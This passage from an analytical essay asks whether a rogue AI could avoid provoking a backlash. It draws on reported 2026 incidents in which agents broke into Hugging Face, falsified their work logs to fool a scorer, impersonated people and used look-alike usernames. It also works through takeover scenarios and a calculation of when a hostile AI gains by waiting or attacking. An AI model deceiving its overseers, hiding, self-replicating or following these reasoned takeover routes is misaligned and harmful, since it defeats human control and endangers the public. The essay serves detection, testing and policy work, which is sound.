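People can also blame an incident on the wrong fault. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the test environments should not have been connected to the internet. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless, and had interpreted evidence in ways that excused continuing. Anthropic was responsible on either account, but the later one gives a reason to fix the models as well as the connection. If the public had heard only the July account, it would have had little reason to worry about the models.

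The bigger risk is that people would punish the developer and think they had dealt with the problem. Lyall suspected that some Chechen villagers blamed the rebels for drawing Russian fire, which reduced pressure on the army that was shelling them. A rogue AI might benefit in the same way if the public directed its anger at a chief executive. Blaming the company would do no harm while the AI was only on the company's machines, since the company would have to shut it down. But if copies were running elsewhere, a fine would not stop them, and a company defending itself in court might be less willing to share what it knew.

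### Looking for rogue AI from outside

If developers have reasons to keep quiet, outsiders could try to detect rogue AIs themselves. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that they use open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from information that anyone can find. The researchers interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and weapons monitoring, and listed 12 traces that an AI outside human control might leave.

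They give priority to three methods:

- collecting conversations that users have posted online in which an AI deceived or defied them
- watching internet records for signs that an AI has made unexpected connections or copied itself to new machines
- comparing what an AI tells its operators with what it actually does

The first is already under way at a project called the Loss of Control Observatory, which has documented hundreds of incidents from public conversations. But an AI that has escaped and is hiding will not chat with users, so this method is better suited to finding early signs of bad behaviour in models that companies have released.

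The second sounds more useful against a rogue AI, but it is also harder. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of spotting replication from public information as low, but high if regulators can see private records. Their interviewees had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that relies on such a model has to contact it for every step of its reasoning. But outsiders generally cannot see that traffic, and an AI running on chips it had hijacked would not need to send it.

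Bollinger and colleagues accept that open sources cannot be used to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They warn that people check an AI's work less carefully as it proves useful, so its operators may be the last to notice a change. They could not test their methods on a confirmed case because they knew of none.

A kind of test followed within three months, when the Nightingale researchers published their data on the wiki. Within hours, an independent German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, was finding more sites by having his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents used. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on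 the open web* (2026).

This was impressive work for a few volunteers, and it shows that outsiders can find things a company has not disclosed. But they made these finds about two months after most of the activity on the original wiki had stopped. Many of the finds lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not trace most of the new sites to any company. They also knew which phrases to search for only because of the first discovery. An AI that didn't use distinctive phrases would have left them far fewer clues.

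Public records can be unreliable too. Bollinger and colleagues include databases of AI incidents among their 12 traces. The OECD runs one that uses AI to summarise news reports. The wiki incident happened in 2026, but the entry *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and a second entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates its start to May 2023. Anyone using the database to look for a trend would count the incident twice and place it in the wrong years.

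### Measuring what investigators miss

Nobody knows how many incidents have gone unnoticed. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most suspicious, and found no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search can miss incidents without anyone knowing, particularly if an AI does the searching and other AIs can mislead it.

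Developers could measure how many incidents their searches miss by planting fake ones. An outside group would hide, for example, 100 realistic records of agents breaking out among millions of ordinary records, without telling the people or AIs doing the search. Finding no real incidents would then be strong evidence that there were few to find if the searchers had caught 95 of the fakes, but weak evidence if they had caught only 40. The group should make some of the fake agents deceptive, since the real agents that broke out in 2026 mostly were not.

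Attribution needs a different test. Security firms could investigate simulated attacks, some by human hackers, some by people directing an AI, and some by an AI acting alone, which would sometimes try to frame somebody else. The firms should work without the AI developer's records, because a real investigator might not get them. Sceptics would have a much stronger case if the firms did little better than guessing or needed months to get the right answer.

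RAND plans to run its exercise again, and may give some players the ability to trace the attack quickly. It could also falsely tell some groups that China was responsible, and see how much evidence they need to change their minds.

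## Whether a rogue AI could avoid visible atrocities

Violent groups usually anger the public by committing a visible atrocity, meaning large, deliberate harm that people recognise as an attack. A rogue AI that avoided such atrocities might keep its unwitting helpers and give governments little reason to look for it.

Human groups also have good reason to avoid atrocities, but many of them kill civilians anyway. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, cites a study in which more than half of insurgent organisations used terrorism at some point in their campaigns. Whether an AI would show more restraint depends on why these groups attack civilians and whether the same reasons would apply to it.

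### Why groups do what hurts them

Abrahms (2015) calls this "The Puzzle of Terrorism" in *Why Groups Use Terrorism*. Islamic State said it beheaded the American journalist James Foley to make the United States stop its military operations in Iraq. President Obama responded by expanding the bombing and extending it to Syria.

Abrahms argues that a group's leaders may know that killing civilians is a mistake, but they do not always choose the targets. Low-level members have usually seen less of how the public reacts, and they lack the equipment to attack well-guarded targets. Some also hope that an atrocity will help them rise within the group.

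Abrahms and Potter, in *Explaining Terrorism* (2015), tested in three ways whether militant groups with weak leadership are more likely to attack civilians. First, they compared groups in the Middle East and North Africa, and found that those without centralised leadership were more likely to target civilians. Stam and Potter, in *Explaining Violence Against Civilians* (2013), say this comparison covered over a hundred groups, and that groups whose leaders could not get instructions to the rank and file were also more likely to target civilians. Second, Abrahms and Potter looked at the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan, where groups became much less selective about whom they attacked after drone strikes had weakened their leadership. Third, they studied the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group that turned to terrorism when pressure on its leaders left junior members free to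 do what they already wanted.

The drone strikes are useful evidence because they changed the leadership of existing groups. But the strikes might also have made the survivors angrier, which could lead to more attacks on civilians even if the leaders kept control.

If leaders of militant groups dislike attacks on civilians, they should be reluctant to claim them. Abrahms and Conrad tested this in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (2016), using a worldwide database of attacks up to 2011. Groups claimed 16.5 percent of their attacks on military and government targets and 11.6 percent of those on civilians. With other factors held constant, they were 29 percent less likely to claim an attack if it hit civilians. The Taliban, whose code of conduct told fighters to avoid civilian deaths, claimed 42 percent of its attacks on military and government targets and 27 percent of its attacks on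 civilians.

A leader who had ordered a massacre might also keep quiet about it, so these figures don't prove that the leaders disapproved. Private letters found in Osama bin Laden's compound are better evidence. In them, al-Qaeda's leaders told one another and allied groups to kill fewer Muslim civilians, because the killings in Iraq had damaged al-Qaeda's reputation.

Other researchers doubt that undisciplined followers are the main cause. Logan, Crayne and colleagues (2025), in *Older and Wiser*, followed 120 leaders of 77 terrorist groups and found that more experienced leaders devoted a larger share of their attacks to soft targets, the opposite of what Abrahms's theory predicts. Martha Crenshaw, in *Forum 27 (2021) on Max Abrahms. Rules for Rebels* (Wirtz, Crenshaw and Cronin, 2021), points out that a weak group may attack civilians because it can't reach anyone else, whoever leads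 it. She also asks why followers bloodthirsty enough to need restraining would leave because bloodshed repels them.

The causes probably vary from group to group. Some of them would apply to an AI much more than others.

### Whether the copies would obey

A rogue AI would probably run as many copies, and one of them could commit an atrocity that exposed the rest. If it ran as a single copy, it would have no followers to control.

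Copies of one model will probably behave alike because they share the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. No copy has worse judgement than the others, as an inexperienced soldier might, and none has a family member to avenge.

However, a copy's behaviour also depends on the text it has been working with, including its instructions, its progress on its task and any messages from other copies. It also depends on chance, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A copy that had just read that engineers were about to delete it might act very differently from one doing a company's accounts. The copies would have to send messages to agree on a plan, and messages can expose a group. James Wirtz notes that American intelligence found bin Laden by first identifying his courier.

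The agents that attacked Hugging Face were somewhat disciplined. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95 percent of them were copies of one internal OpenAI model. The agents invented rules for working together that let an agent own a task, tell the others to hold off, or veto a plan.

The rules sometimes worked. One agent gained access to an email account through a computer the group had broken into, and asked the others whether it should write to a researcher for access to some data. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. But a different agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky proposal, and another noticed that many agents were ignoring a hold. After one agent accidentally impersonated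 another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

The agents had too little discipline for an army, but they had developed that much within a week, without human help, and a later group might start with better rules.

A single copy of a rogue AI could cause a scandal. If each of 700 copies had a one in a thousand chance of committing an outrage, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50 percent. Real copies would tend to make the same decisions, which would make a lone outrage less likely, but if one copy misjudged how people would react, hundreds might make the same mistake together.

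Discipline could also make an AI more dangerous. Heger, Jung and Wong (2012) argue in *Organizing for Resistance* that hierarchical groups carry out more lethal attacks, partly because their members can specialise and their chain of command is clear. An AI whose copies followed a central plan might commit fewer but much larger atrocities.

### Competition with other AIs

Armed groups that compete for the same supporters may try to outdo one another in violence, which political scientists call outbidding. The evidence for outbidding is mixed. *Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint* argues that when groups in a civil war fight one another, they shift their attacks away from civilians. *Restrained Insurgents* (2023) describes how Algeria's GSPC and al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen competed with rivals by condemning violence against civilians.

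Rogue AIs would have little reason to outdo one another in violence because they would not be recruiting from the public. They might compete for chips, though, and an AI that expected a rival to seize power next year might attack prematurely. Two AIs could also do a lot of visible damage by fighting, for example if each tried to disable the data centres the other was using. The losing AI could tell people where to find its rival.

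### Knowing whom to attack

Kalyvas blames much indiscriminate killing on the difficulty of identifying enemies. A capable AI might identify them more easily, because it could read stolen messages to find out who was looking for it. It would then have no need to attack a whole town to stop one investigator.

But killing a carefully chosen victim can also provoke a backlash, as the murder of Aldo Moro did. If the security engineers investigating an AI began to die, other people would take over and try much harder. The AI would probably do better to mislead the engineers, but to realize this it would have to understand how people react, which the agents in the Hugging Face attack hardly considered.

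### Threats and demands

Some groups want the public to know what they have done. Abrahms's *Rules for Rebels* contrasts Hezbollah, which denies or apologises for its carnage, with Islamic State, which brags about its attacks on social media. A group that wants to frighten a government into concessions has to say who it is and what it wants.

Abrahms thinks terrorism hardly ever works. In a survey of civil wars, which Crenshaw cites, Virginia Page Fortna likewise found that groups using terrorism usually fail to win. But Fortna also found that these groups last longer, which is hard to reconcile with Nawaz's finding that groups killing more civilians tended to end sooner. If Fortna is right, terrorism might be somewhat useful to an AI whose only goal was to keep running.

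An AI would need to threaten people only if it could not get what it wanted through payment, deception or hacking. Even then, it could blackmail one official in private. If it made a public demand, it would most likely demand that nobody switch it off. People might not believe the threat behind that demand until the AI had shown what it could do, and that demonstration might be the atrocity that united them against it.

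### Fear of being shut down

An AI that expects its developers to delete it next week has less reason to care about its reputation. The threat of replacement may motivate AIs more strongly than most human groups, because AI companies replace their models so often. As titotal suggests, an AI facing replacement might attack even if its chances were very poor.

Nobody knows whether AIs would care that much about survival. The agents in July sometimes sacrificed their own tasks for the group, and one went ahead with a risky experiment after another agent asked it to accept "permadeath". Such a group might readily sacrifice one copy but still fight if people threatened all of them.

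Developers could weaken the motive by storing old models instead of deleting them. This would help only if the AI believed it would be stored and cared about that. If it wanted to achieve something in the world, being switched off in an archive would be little better than deletion.

### Three ways to avoid a backlash

An AI could avoid a backlash in three ways:

- **No visible harm.** The AI gains power by being useful, or by theft and deception that hardly anyone notices.
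- **Disguised harm.** People see the damage but think it was an accident, a natural disaster or a crime by other people.
- **Decisive harm.** The attack is so large that nobody who survives it can fight back.

Doing no visible harm mainly requires patience. An AI that disguised its attacks would have to fool every investigator who looked closely, and one mistake might lead people to re-examine earlier disasters. A decisive attack would require enormous power, and the AI could not rehearse it without alarming people.

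An AI could also combine these methods. It might do no visible harm for years and then attack decisively, as in AI 2027, the scenario behind the exercise in Washington. In the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI also causes harm and disguises it.

### AI 2027

In one of the two endings of AI 2027, people decide not to slow AI development and the AI takes over. Researchers at a fictional American company find evidence that their most advanced AI is working against them. The news leaks and the public is angry, but a committee of company leaders and officials keeps the AI in use because China is close behind. The AI then designs a successor that is loyal to it.

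For the next few years the successor advises the government, makes people richer and runs factories that build robots, which the United States and China both want for their arms race. The two countries' AIs secretly make a deal and present it to humans as a peace treaty. In 2030, when the robots can keep the economy going without people, the AI kills almost everyone. Until then it has done no visible harm, so the public has had no atrocity to react to.

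The story requires the company and the government to ignore strong evidence of danger because nobody has died yet. The AI must also keep the trust of suspicious officials for years, and none of its many copies may reveal the plan. Robots must replace human workers within a few years, and AIs built by rival countries must keep a bargain.

The early warning is the most believable part, because the July incident also alarmed people without stopping AI development. The part about robots is more doubtful, because building them takes time and any delay would give people longer to discover the plan.

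### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable, built by a fictional company. Sable escapes the company's control unnoticed and runs copies of itself on other computers. It is not yet a superintelligence and still needs people, so it gets money and human helpers while staying hidden. It also treats the possibility that another company will build a stronger AI as a threat.

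Sable then causes a pandemic. People see the deaths but do not realise that an AI is responsible. They turn to AI to find treatments and to do the work of the sick and the dead, so the disaster gives Sable more computing power and makes society more dependent on it. Eventually Sable becomes so capable that it no longer needs anyone, and humanity dies out as Sable remakes the planet for its own purposes.

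The AI's disguise would have to hold up better in this story than in AI 2027. Scientists all over the world would study the disease, and they would all have to miss its origin or fail to convince anyone. Governments would also have to respond by relying more on AI. That is plausible if AI is the best source of treatments, though some countries might restrict biological research and the AIs that assist it.

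A story with many steps is less likely to come true than any single step. If a plan had five steps, each with a 70 percent chance of working if the earlier ones did, it would succeed only about 17 percent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the Sable story is only an illustration, and that a real superintelligence would find a better route than two human writers could. This is a fair defence of their conclusion, but it means the story adds little evidence for it. The argument still depends on whether an AI would be that capable while people could still stop it.

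### What the agents did in 2026

The Hugging Face attack is evidence that a rogue AI would be less patient than the AI in these stories. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined in, although many had written that the attack was outside their task. Agents sometimes questioned whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using stolen passwords.

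A group that rushes into an attack like this does not seem capable of waiting years for the right moment. But the agents could hide things when they saw a reason to. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they developed ways to falsify those records. About 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained at least one faked command. The agents put much less effort into deceiving humans, probably because they did not think a human would affect their scores.

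Agents in other incidents did try to deceive people. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills when one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), the agent invented several people to persuade the project's maintainers to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. On the German wiki, agents copied an administrator's name, replacing one letter with a Cyrillic letter that looks almost the same.

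These disguises were inventive but did not work very well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that a human maintainer saw through the fake identities and rejected the code. The agent had also used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, which set off a security alert.

All these agents were still working on tests, and none had anything to gain from killing people, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether an AI would avoid an atrocity that might help it. They do show that agents will pose as people without anyone telling them to.

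### What restraint would cost the AI

An AI that waits for a better moment may not get one, since people or a rival AI might stop it first. It would also have to pass up easy ways to gain money and computing power if somebody might notice them.

Suppose an AI would have a 30 percent chance of winning if it attacked now and an 80 percent chance after five more years of preparation. If people had a 10 percent chance of discovering and stopping it each year, its chance of staying hidden for all five years would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Its chance of winning by waiting would be 0.59 × 0.8, or 47 percent, so it should wait. If the yearly chance of discovery were 20 percent, waiting would give it only a 26 percent chance of winning, so it should attack now.

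Better detection would therefore reduce the AI's best chance of winning from 47 to 30 percent, but it would also lead it to attack sooner and make a fight more likely. People could avoid some of this by improving their defences along with detection, so that an immediate attack looked hopeless. An AI with no good option might still attack out of desperation, but it might instead follow instructions.

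Restraint has another drawback for an AI that wants power soon. While it waits, it has to do useful work for people, and some of that work could help them find it or defend themselves. It could do the work badly on purpose, but then its developers might investigate or replace it. If a good opportunity to take power never came, a hostile AI might keep doing useful work for as long as it existed.

### Testing for restraint

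Researchers could start by measuring whether copies of a model behave alike. They could put thousands of copies in the same simulated crisis, give each a different history, and count how many do something that would cause a public outcry. If one in a thousand did, a large group of copies would struggle to stay hidden for long. Researchers could then repeat the test and let the copies message each other, to see whether they could restrain one another.

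A longer simulation could test whether a model avoids harm because people would punish it. Researchers would give the model a goal it could reach faster by hurting simulated people. In some runs the public would see the harm and try to shut the model down, and in others the public would blame someone else. A model that caused harm only when someone else would be blamed would be much more worrying than one that caused harm in both cases, because people might never notice the first model's attacks. Researchers could also tell some copies of the model that they would be replaced the next day, to see whether they became reckless.

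A model might behave well in these tests because it recognised them as tests. Researchers could look for signs of this in its reasoning and internal activity but might miss them. Bad results would therefore be more informative than good ones. If the most capable models kept committing obvious outrages in simulations that punished them for it, the patient AI in the two stories would look much less likely.

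## Whether anger would become coordinated action in time

A rogue AI that failed to restrain itself would make people angry, but angry people can still be too slow. After the AI escaped, they would have to notice the harm, trace it to an AI, decide what to do, and then do it. They would succeed only if:

time to notice + time to attribute + time to decide + time to act < time until the AI no longer depends on anything people can cut off

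Both sides of this inequality start from the moment the AI leaves human control.

The times for the four steps add up, so a day lost at any step delays the response by a day. It helps little that engineers can close a data centre in an hour if ministers argue for a month first. But some steps can overlap. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the players were willing to isolate suspect data centres before they knew who was attacking.

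People might have years to act, since an AI would need that long to replace the workers who repair servers and make chips, unless robots improved very quickly. But people could lose sooner if the AI had spread to machines all over the world, because stopping it might then require cutting off the electricity that everyone uses, and they might not be willing to do that.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a rogue AI's copies double every *k* days. If people act *d* days later than they could have, they face 2^(d/k) times as many copies. Nobody has measured how fast a capable AI could spread through defended networks, so the table shows results for three values of *k*.

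| Delay | Doubling every 3 days | Every 7 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days (from Hugging Face's announcement to OpenAI's) | 3.2 times as many | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 15 days (the reporting deadline in one proposed US law) | 32 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 1,024 | 20 | 2 |
| 90 days | 1 billion | 7,400 | 8 |

An AI doubling every three days would have taken all the machines it could get long before the 90 days were up, so it could not actually multiply a billionfold. At the slowest rate, a month's delay would be unfortunate but probably not decisive.

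Extra copies matter because people have to find every one. Suppose searchers have a 99 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. With ten copies, they have a 90 percent chance of finding them all. With 100 copies the chance is 37 percent, and with 1,000 it is about one in 23,000. If the copies doubled every week, they would grow from ten to 100 in 23 days.

The assumption of steady doubling probably overstates how fast the AI would spread, because the AI would take the easiest machines first. Every new machine also has an owner who might notice something odd. Growing fast would therefore get the AI noticed sooner, and an AI that wanted to stay hidden might choose to grow slowly.

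### Worry that was there already

Most Americans are worried about AI, and most of those seem to have been worried before AI agents broke into anyone's computers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 percent, hardly changed since March.

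Two other surveys also suggest little change. A survey published in June, cited in the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, found that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC put the figure at 64 percent (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). The questions may have differed, which could obscure a small shift, but a surge of alarm would probably have shown up.

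The incidents may have changed opinion little because the people likely to worry were worried already. Or the incidents may have seemed remote, since they involved stolen test answers and companies most people had never heard of. Only the second explanation leaves much room for opinion to move after a deadly attack.

When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous agents doing so. The public might therefore look for a human culprit first and take longer to attribute the harm to an AI. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worry about models acting on their own to harm people.

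The main obstacle to turning worry about AI into action is that few people treat it as a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June. In the poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25 percent of all voters polled, did not put AI in their top two.

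Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, offer three explanations for this. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group.

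These obstacles apply to warnings, and an actual attack would remove at least one of them. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, and Trippenbach and colleagues think this was partly because many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. People who had lived through an attack by an AI would have similar memories. Internet searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Those deaths apparently interested people more than years of warnings about extinction had.

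Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, makes a similar comparison with abortion. Polls showed that Americans opposed ending *Roe v. Wade*, but they did not show how badly ending it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so. If Jain is right, the 6 percent figure is weak evidence of what voters would care about in the week after a disaster.

### Support for an off switch

People would not need much persuading that someone should be able to turn AI off. In June the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 86 percent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with hardly any difference between the parties. In the October poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

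Agreeing with a pollster has no consequences, however, whereas a real shutdown might stop a voter's employer from doing business. Poll answers also depend on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute found 57 percent support for banning a local data centre when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent when the alternative included safeguards. After an attack, a company that promised better safeguards might therefore win over many people who would otherwise want its machines switched off.

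The November midterm elections gave voters a chance to act on these opinions, but it is unclear whether they did. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a group that campaigns for AI safety, called the midterms the "AI election" and said voters had rejected Big Tech. But Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

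### What the AI companies did

The best evidence so far about how concern turns into action comes from the four months after OpenAI's announcement, when people made many statements but took far fewer binding steps.

A week after the announcement, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi called it the most important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

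None of the companies would slow down alone, for fear of losing ground to rivals or to China, so they wanted the government's help (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

That fear should be weaker when the aim is to catch one escaped AI. A company that helps to find an attacker gives up very little, and it may be the next victim if it doesn't help. But the fear would return if people could stop the attacker only by switching off ordinary AI services too, because the first company to switch off its services would lose customers to any rival that kept running.

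OpenAI did take some steps that set back its own work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced it to pause training its models. It also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. These steps fully qualify as effective opposition, and OpenAI took them quickly, but only because the model was on its own machines and the company knew where to look.

OpenAI's other pauses were temporary. In August it stopped internal uses of its new model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security rules. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI also slowed its research. Altman said the company still planned to release Astra. In September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delays may have made the model safer,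 but nothing required OpenAI to wait that long or its competitors to wait at all.

### What governments did

Governments acted fastest where they already had the power to act. Even before the attack on Hugging Face, the Trump administration had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. It had also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials were worried about what the models could do, and knew of no AI that had escaped. But the suspension showed that the US government can take a leading model off the market without waiting for Congress.

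After the July incidents, state and federal officials turned to laws on consumer protection and public nuisance:

- On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI, as described in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The states also told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack. Later that month Alabama opened its own investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).
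- In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena can force a company to hand over information, but it does not stop an AI.
- On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had identified.

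The California suit came 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, and a judgment could take years. Information can also be slow to reach the people who need it. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, officials with subpoena power failed for months to learn what had happened inside one company that was not in hiding.

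Congress did less. By mid-September, it had essentially lost its chance to pass anything before the midterms, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena, 2026). In September, the Senate blocked a bill by the Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to include a way for people to shut their systems down.

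The two bills most relevant to rogue AI had not become law by the end of November. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the department could intervene when a model took a risky action its developer had not intended. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day.

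Lieu's bill took only two days to introduce, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in committee four months later. Lieu hopes to pass it before the new Congress meets in January, when he will join the Democratic leadership.

The bill would probably not have covered the attack that inspired it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents that happen outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, enough time for a rogue AI that doubled its number of copies every week to more than quadruple it.

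The Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further by letting the government suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Center for AI Safety. A dispute over whether the bill should override state laws has helped delay its sponsors. In November Trahan published an outline that would keep the stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no new text has followed.

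A more basic limit of both bills is that an order to a developer would not stop copies of the AI on hacked or rented machines, so the government might also need to reach hundreds of other machine owners.

Bill Gates thinks the discussion is premature. He told NBC News that AIs cannot yet take over computers by themselves in a way that prevents people from shutting them down, and that Congress should require monitoring instead. He is right that a shutdown switch is useless if nobody knows when to press it, but monitoring only helps if someone has the authority to act on what it finds, and writing that authority into law takes time.

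### Trump and Xi

An emergency shutdown in the United States might depend on President Donald Trump, whose position kept changing. In September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). In October he created a task force on superintelligence. By early November he did not mind guardrails if they kept the country from falling far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Later that month he told foreign leaders that he opposed any robust regulation (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

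These remarks are mostly about regulating an industry. A president who dislikes regulation might be willing to attack a rogue AI that had killed Americans. But if he had recently called the danger a hoax, his officials might take longer to tell him it was happening.

In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, but he gave no details. The incident channel may prove more useful than the broader talks. If a cyberattack struck both countries at once, each would need to find out within hours whether the other was responsible, and they would have no time to negotiate a treaty.

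### Small damage and large

The slow response to the July incidents is weak evidence of how quickly people would act against a more harmful AI, because the incidents did so little damage. The agents killed nobody and had stopped by the time the public heard about them, so no attack was in progress during the four months that members of Congress spent on a bill.

The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how much faster Congress can act when thousands of people have died. Congress authorised the use of military force three days later. The Patriot Act, which gave investigators new powers, became law 45 days after the attacks. This was very quick for a long and controversial law, but an AI whose copies doubled every week would have had 86 times as many by then. Congress could move faster on military force because the president already had an army to send.

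### Closing the sky

Air traffic controllers gave the most impressive response on 11 September. The first hijacked plane struck the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. At about 9:25 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all takeoffs nationwide. At 9:42 its command centre learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, who was running the centre on his first day in the job, then ordered every aircraft in American airspace to land at the nearest airport. According to the 9/11 Commission, about 4,500 aircraft soon landed without an accident.

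No official had given that order before, yet it worked within hours. One office had the authority to give it, and controllers could speak to almost every pilot by radio. The pilots were trained to obey and had somewhere to land. The disruption was also bearable, since passengers could wait a few days or take a bus.

But the order had no effect on the hijackers. By the time Sliney gave it, three of the four hijacked planes had already hit their targets. The passengers on the fourth, United Airlines Flight 93, learned about the other attacks by phone and fought back about half an hour after the hijacking began. They could act so quickly because the attackers were on the same plane, whereas people angry at a rogue AI would usually not know where it was.

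An order to shut down AI services would have the same weakness, since law-abiding companies would comply but the rogue AI would carry on. The order might still help, because if data centres stopped most of their ordinary AI work, investigators could look more closely at whatever was still running. But they would need to keep some AI systems for the search, which the players in the Washington exercise realized too late.

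### Grounding the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX case includes both a slow response and a fast one. On 29 October 2018, a new MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea and killed 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond if the plane's software wrongly pushed its nose down, and let the MAX keep flying. In December, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

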